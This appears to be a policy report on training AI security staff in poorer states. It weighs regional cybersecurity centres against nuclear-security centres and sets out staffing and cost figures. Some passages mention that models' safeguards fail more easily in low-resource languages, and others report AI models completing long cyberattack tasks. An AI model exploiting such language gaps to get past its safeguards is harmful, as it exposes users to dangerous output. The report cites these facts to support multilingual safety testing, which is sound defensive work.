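Surveys of employers also leave out people who have the skills but no suitable job. A country may have computer science graduates who could become good network defenders after six months under an experienced colleague, yet every advertised post requires three years' experience. In ISC2's survey, a quarter of respondents said their organisations lacked the time or resources to train their cybersecurity staff. Where graduates cannot get that experience, paying for supervised first jobs may do more good than another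 classroom course.

### Regional cybersecurity centres

Poorer states can build on the foreign-funded cybersecurity training centres that already exist in several regions. Singapore launched the ASEAN–Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence in 2019, with S$30 million for its first five years. It offers members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) courses on cyber strategy, law and international rules, as well as technical training for national incident response teams. Its students include diplomats and technicians, which helps small governments where the same few officials both draft cybersecurity laws and respond to attacks.

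The ASEAN–Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre, which opened in Bangkok in 2018, is more technical. Its original courses taught people to respond to a simulated attack, collect digital evidence and take apart malicious software. It aimed to train about 700 people in four years, or 17 or 18 a year from each of the ten countries then in ASEAN. One country's trainees from a single year could fill three posts around the clock at one data centre, if they all stayed and worked there. That would be a substantial contribution for Laos but a very small one for Indonesia, which has over 270 million people.

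The Latin America and Caribbean Cyber Competence Centre (LAC4) opened in Santo Domingo in May 2022. The European Union pays for it, and Estonia's national cybersecurity authority set it up through an EU project. It brings in European specialists to teach officials about national strategies, incident response and cybercrime, often through exercises. Estonia is a good partner for small countries because it has only 1.4 million people and has had to protect an unusually digital government.

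None of the three was set up to teach AI security, and all three began before most governments were using chatbots. Their original courses prepare people well for incident response and to some extent for network defence and regulation, but are much less useful to a custodian of model weights or a vetting officer. All three could add AI to existing courses fairly easily. For instance, an exercise in which hackers break into a ministry's mail server could have them alter the ministry's AI model instead, and much of the response would be the same.

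Their results are as hard to judge as those of the nuclear centres. But incident response is easier to test than border security, because an instructor can stage the same attack for a team before and after a course without a field exercise.

### Programmes from the UN, China and the AI institutes

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) holds exercises in which national incident response teams practise together, which trains people for a job that AI security needs. In 2025 it also launched the AI Skills Coalition, which offers online AI courses from many organisations. These courses mostly explain AI to officials and the public. A general AI course may help someone ask a supplier better questions, but it wouldn't prepare them to investigate a break-in.

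China has made AI training part of its diplomacy towards developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping these countries develop AI skills. China held a first international workshop in Shanghai that September and promised ten training programmes by the end of 2025. The programmes are broad introductions to AI technology, its uses and its governance. They may help an official writing a national AI policy, but they include little practical security training. Regulators trained in Beijing or Washington may also learn to see AI through their hosts' interests, so it would be sensible for governments to send people to both.

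Government institutes that test AI come closest to the AI-specific part of the work. Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and Kenya was the only African founder. In a joint exercise published in 2025, members tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili. A poorer state can contribute language skills to such tests that a rich one can't easily supply. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in a language its developers hardly tested, and only someone fluent in that language is likely to notice.

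The British institute has also published its testing software, Inspect, free of charge, so a university in Nairobi or Dhaka could teach with it. But students would still need a supervisor who can explain why a test gave a misleading result. The network exists for joint research among its members and doesn't run a school for the many countries outside it.

| Programme | Main subjects | Closest AI security jobs | AI security content |
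|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN–Singapore centre | Cyber policy, law, incident response | Incident responder, regulator | Little in its original programme |
| ASEAN–Japan centre | Incident response, digital evidence, malicious software | Incident responder, network defender | None in its original courses |
| LAC4 | National strategy, incident response, cybercrime | Incident responder, regulator | Little in its original programme |
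| ITU exercises and online courses | Joint incident response; general AI skills | Incident responder | Some, mostly introductory |
| Chinese programmes | AI technology, uses and governance | Regulator | Little practical training |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing of AI models | AI tester | High, but for few people |

Incident responders therefore have the widest choice of training, while AI testers have good free tools but few places to learn under supervision. The table lists little training in data-centre security, vetting or the custody of model weights. This gap matters more for data centres, which many poorer states are building, than for custody of weights, which few of them need.

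Employers can fill some gaps more cheaply. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said their organisations encouraged staff to use free training from security vendors, although such training naturally favours the vendor's own products. Another quarter said their organisations were using AI and automation to make up for missing skills. These tools may help a small team do more work, but adopting them also takes skill. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54 per cent of respondents said that limited knowledge and skills made it harder to adopt AI for cybersecurity.

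Volunteers can also help. The World Economic Forum describes CyberPeace Builders, a programme that finds skilled volunteers to help non-governmental organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. A volunteer can set up a charity's passwords and backups in a few days and show the staff how to maintain them. A ministry with a data centre could use similar help to plan its defences, but it would still need its own staff to monitor the centre around the clock.

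## Whether the centre model suits AI security

To copy the nuclear model, a donor would help a poorer state build a centre for AI security staff, train its first instructors and then leave the state to run it. The plan depends on seven premises:

1. A lack of training is the main reason for the shortage of staff, ahead of low pay and unfunded posts.
2. The work changes slowly enough for a centre to teach it.
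3. Foreign instructors can teach it without helping attackers.
4. A state centre can reach the employers, many of which are private companies.
5. People stay in the work after their training.
6. Donors remain interested for years.
7. One country has enough trainees to fill a centre.

The centre model can still work when one of its assumptions is false, if its designers adapt it. For example, a country with too few trainees can share a centre with its neighbours.

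### Proposals so far

Published proposals for centres to train AI security staff in poorer states are hard to find. The closest ones would teach AI in general or create an international body to monitor AI. The case for copying the nuclear centres is therefore an argument by analogy.

The closest counterpart to the NSSC Network is the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which started in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with UN support. Saudi Arabia and Kenya first called for it. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, argued that countries need such centres to adopt AI safely and catch up with richer states, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026) reports that the network has members from 19 countries and organisations, who plan to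 develop courses together and widen access to computing and data. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that members list the services they can provide on "offer sheets", and that the network is drafting blueprints for countries without a centre.

Security is not one of the network's main subjects. In The Citizen's *Tanzania enters Global AI network to drive digital transformation*, the head of a Tanzanian university that joined the network lists four areas of work: AI foundations, AI enablers, capacity development and open science. Members also plan to work on joint ways of evaluating AI systems, which would help AI testers. But the network promotes open data and open models, so it has little reason to teach people how to protect secret ones.

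Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes an "IAEA for AI" that would monitor how states regulate the most capable models. States without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The agency would also promote access to AI and share its benefits, and training would fit into that work. The certification requirement would give a poorer state a strong reason to train regulators, though it could also encourage courses that teach officials little more than how to pass an inspection.

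Critics object that states disagree about the risks, that software is too intangible to monitor and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that the main states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. He also expects the largest training runs to need about five gigawatts of power by 2030 if trends continue, which would make them hard to hide. This matters little to a health ministry that runs a published model on a few servers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that most analyses stress the differences between the two fields, and that critics often point to the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement. These difficulties are less relevant to centres that train network defenders, because training does not involve enforcement.

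Some related proposals also include training. Arguello wants developing countries to receive help with military AI that covers legal, technical and procurement skills together. According to Kisii University's *New research project on computer security for nuclear AI*, the IAEA has invited research institutions to join a project on protecting AI systems in the nuclear sector, which will also develop training frameworks. Some nuclear support centres may therefore end up teaching AI security, at least to staff at nuclear sites.

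### When training is what's missing

ISC2's respondents blamed staff shortages on a lack of money to hire people about as often as on a lack of skilled candidates, so on average training solves only part of the problem. In a particular ministry, it may solve all of it or none.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has reached a similar view of AI skills in general. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN Innovation Network's summary of the panel's work, says that computing power, models and training numbers are only a partial measure of a country's capacity. Countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

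A supporter of the centre could answer that training creates posts. A finance ministry is unlikely to fund a job that nobody in the country can do, but it may agree to hire more people after a few trained ones deal well with a break-in. This is plausible, but the state can test it with a few scholarships and wait to build a centre until the posts exist.

Donors can test this premise before paying for any training places by asking the ministry for a list of approved vacancies and the name of each new employee's supervisor. If the ministry can't produce the list, the money would probably do more good paying salaries for supervised first jobs.

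### How fast the work changes

A good course on guard response at nuclear sites stays useful for years, because guards still have to arrive before an intruder gets through the last door. AI security changes faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures part of this change by testing how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

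In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. By then, AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the best models properly.

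Conner's fictional Centralia allowed 24 months to design and develop its courses. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold over those 24 months, from 16 minutes to just over two hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold, to around nine hours. A course planned around the attackers of its first year would prepare people for much weaker attacks than they would face after graduating. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but the newest models have so far exceeded it.

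These figures have several weaknesses as a guide to training. AISI has timed experts on only a few attempts at the longest tasks, and its tests cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. In a separate test, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, but it started with access to the network, which nobody was defending. The tests also measure attackers' abilities, so they don't show how quickly a defender's tasks change.

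Many of those tasks change slowly. Limiting what each account can open, installing updates promptly and testing backups hinder attackers of any kind. AISI advises investing in strong basic security now, which suggests that a course on the basics is still worth teaching.

The remaining material is expensive to keep current. A ten-week course might spend eight weeks on basic security and two on current attacks and AI systems. If an instructor needs ten weeks to prepare each week of teaching, and the two weeks need rewriting twice a year, the revisions take 40 weeks a year, which is almost a full-time job. A centre with 200 trainees a year can probably afford that, but one with ten can't.

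Nuclear centres will have some of the same trouble. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, recommends nuclear security measures that take account of the changing risks from frontier AI. Courses on the computers that control a plant's doors and cameras may need revising much more often than courses on its fences.

### Whether AI will do the work instead

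If AI tools could soon do most security work, a poorer state would waste money training people for it. The technology news site DIGIT reports that AI models completed under 9 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, an expert-level task that can require ten years' experience. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show that progress continued in 2026. Employers may buy software instead of hiring beginners.

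However, these tests measure whether exercises are completed, which is different from doing a job. They mostly involve breaking into systems, whereas an incident responder may also have to persuade a hospital director to shut down the appointments system.

AI could instead let each person do more. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. This could raise or lower the need for staff. Suppose a ministry's team can fix 20 flaws a month and a new tool finds 200. The team can't fix 180 of them that month, so the ministry may want more staff, at least until the team catches up. Tools that also write and test repairs would reduce the extra work.

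Night shifts offer a clearer saving. If software could watch the sixteen-person data centre's network outside office hours and call somebody when necessary, the network defender's post would need staffing for only about 2,080 hours a year, or 1.2 employees instead of five. The total would fall from about sixteen people to about twelve, but the ministry would have to pay for the software and for people on call.

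Network defenders' work will probably also change. A defender who used to look for suspicious traffic may spend more time checking the software's analysis of it. Attackers can also try to cause errors in that analysis, so defenders will need some of an AI tester's skills.

There is strong evidence that AI can do many security tasks, but much weaker evidence about how many people employers will need. If a small team is already short of staff, better tools are more likely to make up for some of the missing people than to replace the team. A state should still avoid training large numbers of people only to watch screens. If entry-level jobs disappear, a centre will also have to provide the supervised practice that young defenders now get at work.

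### Teaching without helping attackers

The general method of protecting nuclear sites that the United States taught in Beijing is of little use to a thief. In computer security, teaching a method can be dangerous, because someone who learns to break into one type of mail server can remotely attack every organisation that uses it.

A course adds less to that danger than it once did, because attack techniques are widely available online and AI models can now carry out long attacks by themselves. Developers still control access to the strongest models, but AISI expects those models' abilities to become more widely available. As that happens, refusing to teach defenders would protect fewer people from attack.

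A centre can also choose what to teach. Knowing how to update software, read logs and restore a system from backups is of little use to an attacker. A few experienced people may need to practise breaking into systems, and the centre can restrict that course to candidates whose employers have vetted them. It has no reason to teach detailed methods of protecting frontier model weights to people from countries that hold none.

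Vetting by employers doesn't prevent misuse by the employers themselves. A police officer who has learned to collect digital evidence may use that skill against journalists, and a government may move its best graduates into a unit that attacks other countries. Donors who train nuclear guards worry about this less, because knowing how to defend a reactor is of limited use against political opponents. Donors who teach AI security would need to know where each trainee works and what the job involves, and to refuse some governments' candidates. With those limits, foreign instructors could safely teach most of what a poorer state needs.

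### Reaching private employers

Companies and hospitals need a licence to hold nuclear or radioactive material, so regulators can use the list of licence holders to work out whom to train. Few such lists exist for AI. A telephone company can run a model in its own building without telling anyone, and a foreign company may own the country's largest data centre. The people who most need training may therefore work for employers the government has never asked about AI security.

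The government can reach some of them through its own purchases. A health ministry that rents space in a private data centre can make a security course a condition of the contract. This doesn't work for a company that sells nothing to the state, although a bank's regulator may have similar powers. Under Belfield's proposal, governments would also have to know who imports advanced chips, which would make the larger sites easier to find.

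Companies have reasons to stay away even when the course is free. An engineer who describes a recent break-in may have competitors in the class and the regulator teaching it. A centre could use invented incidents and keep its instructors separate from the inspectors, but it would still have to compete with software vendors' free courses. It might do better to invite banks and telephone companies to help run it. The IAEA's 2020 guide similarly allows nuclear centres to involve vendors and other outside organisations.

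A state centre can therefore reach ministries and their suppliers fairly easily, but it has to persuade most other employers to send staff. It should ask those employers what training they want before it designs the courses, because they may prefer subsidised places at a commercial school.

### Staff who can easily leave

Keeping trained people will probably be harder in AI security than in nuclear security. A technician who specialises in a reactor's alarms has few other employers to choose from without moving abroad. An incident responder can work for any bank, or remotely for a foreign company, and more useful training makes it easier to leave.

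The sixteen-person data centre needs about three trained replacements a year at 20 per cent annual turnover, and six or seven at 40 per cent. At the higher rate, the remaining staff spend much of the year teaching newcomers.

The best defence of the centre is that trainees who move to a local bank still protect the country, so a donor who wants better national security need not mind which employer benefits. But the ministry that released them for the course objects to losing them, and may refuse to release anyone next time.

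An employer can require trainees to stay for, say, two years or repay part of the cost. This delays departures, but it may put off good candidates and is hard to enforce against someone who has emigrated. Better pay and interesting work more directly address why people leave. If the ministry can't offer either, a bigger training budget will mostly help other employers.

### How long donors will stay interested

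AI training is attracting a lot of political attention. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In a speech published by the United Nations, he said his proposals for funding AI training and computing included "shared regional centres of excellence and fellowships". By July, more than 20 countries had agreed to contribute to the UN-supported network, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

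The $3 billion is a target, and the financing options Guterres has put to the General Assembly are voluntary. Shared equally among 100 countries, the fund would give each $30 million for skills, data and computing together. Spending on security staff would compete with spending on new computers. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the UN's financing report aims for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". That capacity could include people who can protect what the country has built, but only if governments ask for them.

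At the Geneva launch, China's representative called for more concrete and sustainable cooperation on talent training, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the signatories included ten African and 12 Asian countries.

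Rivalry between donors may help poorer states, since a government that dislikes one offer can look for another. But it also encourages donors to open new centres instead of keeping old ones running. The Nuclear Security Summits, which encouraged many promises of centres, ended after six years. The United States and China seem unlikely to build a joint centre for AI security while their official contacts on nuclear security are poor.

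Donors have less to fear directly from poor AI security abroad than from poor nuclear security. Stolen plutonium could threaten distant countries, while an attack on a health ministry's chatbot mainly harms local patients. Donors still have some interest in improving AI security abroad, because attackers can use a hijacked data centre to reach targets anywhere. That may be enough to sustain a modest programme, but a state would be unwise to build a centre it couldn't afford alone.

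### Filling the places

Even successful nuclear training programmes can be small. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a Bulgarian university that also acts as a support centre has taught more than 80 students from 15 countries in its international master's programme in nuclear security since 2015. That is about eight a year. A master's programme can work well with so few students, particularly in a university that already has lecturers and classrooms, but a separate national centre would struggle.

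A data centre with 16 staff and 20 per cent turnover would take about five years to hire enough newcomers to fill a class of 15. They would also be poorly served by a single class, because a network defender and a security officer who searches visitors need different training. A country would need five such data centres to fill one mixed class each year, and about 15 to fill a separate class for each of the three jobs.

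General AI courses are much easier to fill. Digital Watch reports that in one year 29,000 women registered for Women Elevate, a Saudi online programme, and 6,000 completed it. The organisers report a completion rate of 89 per cent, but 6,000 is only 21 per cent of 29,000, so their figure must exclude many of the women who registered. The enrolment shows that many people want to learn about AI. However, the course takes 26 hours and leads to a basic Microsoft certificate, which few employers would consider enough training to run a data centre's security.

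A national centre could fill its places by teaching cybersecurity to everyone who needs it. If banks, ministries and telephone companies employed 500 network defenders and a fifth left each year, their 100 replacements would fill six or seven classes a year. The centre would then be a cybersecurity school with some lessons on AI, which is probably what most countries of that size need.

### Five ways to organise it

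Instead of setting up a national centre, a poorer state can coordinate existing institutions in a virtual centre, share a regional centre or send people to an international site. It can also exchange staff with another team for some months (secondment) or buy a security service that protects several organisations at once. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each design depends on the seven premises.

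| Premise | National centre | Virtual centre | Regional centre | International site | Secondments or shared services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training is the main limit | High | High | High | High | Some |
| The work is stable | High | Some | Some | Some | Low |
| Teaching abroad is safe | Some | Some | High | High | Some |
| Private employers take part | High | High | Some | Some | Some |
| Staff stay | High | High | High | High | Some |
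| Donors stay interested | High | Low | Some | High | Some |
| One country has enough trainees | High | Some | Low | Low | Low |

A national centre can fail if almost any part of the plan goes wrong. It makes most sense for a large country such as Indonesia or Nigeria, where enough employers need the same training and the state can probably keep the centre open without donors. The centre can also teach in the national language, with local instructors who know which systems employers use.

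A virtual centre costs less than a physical one and is easier to close if the work changes. One official could arrange for a university to teach network defence, the police to teach digital evidence and a bank to lend an instructor. The IAEA's template for a feasibility report lists computer and information security among the subjects a nuclear support centre may choose, so a state that already has such a centre could add AI security without creating another institution. Neither option helps if the country has nobody qualified to teach.

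A regional centre can spread the cost of frequent course revisions over many more trainees. The existing cybersecurity centres in Singapore, Bangkok and Santo Domingo are an obvious place to start. The main difficulty is trust, because an exercise based on a real ministry's network would reveal its weaknesses to other participants. The centre would therefore have to use invented networks.

An international training site is harder to justify for AI security than for nuclear security. Trainees travel to Seibersdorf to use equipment that their own countries can't easily buy. In AI security, much of the practice takes place on simulated networks, which people can reach from home. Some subjects, such as checking a data centre's hardware, have to be taught in person, but that could be done at a much smaller site or in borrowed space at an existing data centre.

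Secondments suit jobs that few people in a country do. A vetting officer or a custodian of model weights might spend six months with an experienced team abroad, if the team trusts the visitor enough to allow useful work. The team could instead send one of its own members to the other country, which avoids giving a foreign visitor access to its systems. A few exchanges may teach more than a course, but the team's busiest people have to do the teaching.

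A shared service goes beyond training and does the work itself. Staffing one network defender's post around the clock costs about $155,000 a year if each person costs $30,000. If five small states shared the post, each would pay about $31,000, roughly the cost of one employee. They could also afford to update the team's training often. However, an intruder who took over the shared service might reach all five states, and patients may object to a foreign team seeing their records. The service should therefore receive alarms and technical logs but not patient records, and each state needs someone in the country who can act on a warning.

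For most small states, a combination of designs looks better than any single one. They could buy night-time monitoring together, send new staff to a regional course and have one official coordinate the rest.

### A state with one data centre

The IAEA's feasibility test is a good way to check whether the centre model suits AI security in a small state with one data centre and sixteen security staff. The government first has to decide who is responsible for what, such as who can order the data centre to disconnect from the internet during an attack. It also needs a committee that includes the health ministry, the police and the data centre's operator.

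The committee then compares needs with resources. The sixteen people include about five network defenders, five incident responders and five security officers. If a fifth of them leave each year, each of the three roles needs about one new person a year. The committee should also ask how many of the sixteen posts are funded, and whether people leave for reasons that training can't change.

The next step in the IAEA's template is to check whether another option is "available and preferable", before considering possible forms of centre. Conner's Centralia skipped this comparison. Here the comparison is decisive, even with rough figures. Suppose a place on a full course abroad costs $10,000 including travel, and a place on a short refresher course costs $2,000. Training 3.2 newcomers a year would cost $32,000, and annual refreshers for all sixteen staff would cost another $32,000, for a total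 of $64,000 a year.

Even a tiny national centre would need a director, two instructors and an administrator. Salaries of $30,000 each would total $120,000 a year, before any spending on premises or equipment. Two instructors would also struggle to train people for three different jobs and keep the courses current. If staff turnover doubled to 40 per cent, training abroad would cost $96,000, still less than the centre's salaries. At 20 per cent turnover, the state would need about 30 security staff before the costs were equal, and more once it counted the building and equipment.

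By this test, the state should therefore not build a centre. Training people abroad would save it at least $56,000 a year, enough to raise each of the sixteen salaries by $3,500, or about 12 per cent. That raise might do more to keep people than any course.

The answer could change if neighbours refused to share their courses, if the government planned several more data centres, or if most of its staff couldn't study in a foreign language. For nuclear centres, the IAEA's guide similarly suggests regional sharing only where a neighbour is willing and able to help.

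Countries should in any case do their own testing of AI systems in local languages. According to UNIN, the UN's scientific panel found that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A few AI testers at a national university could check a tax office chatbot for this weakness, for example, using free software and borrowed desks.
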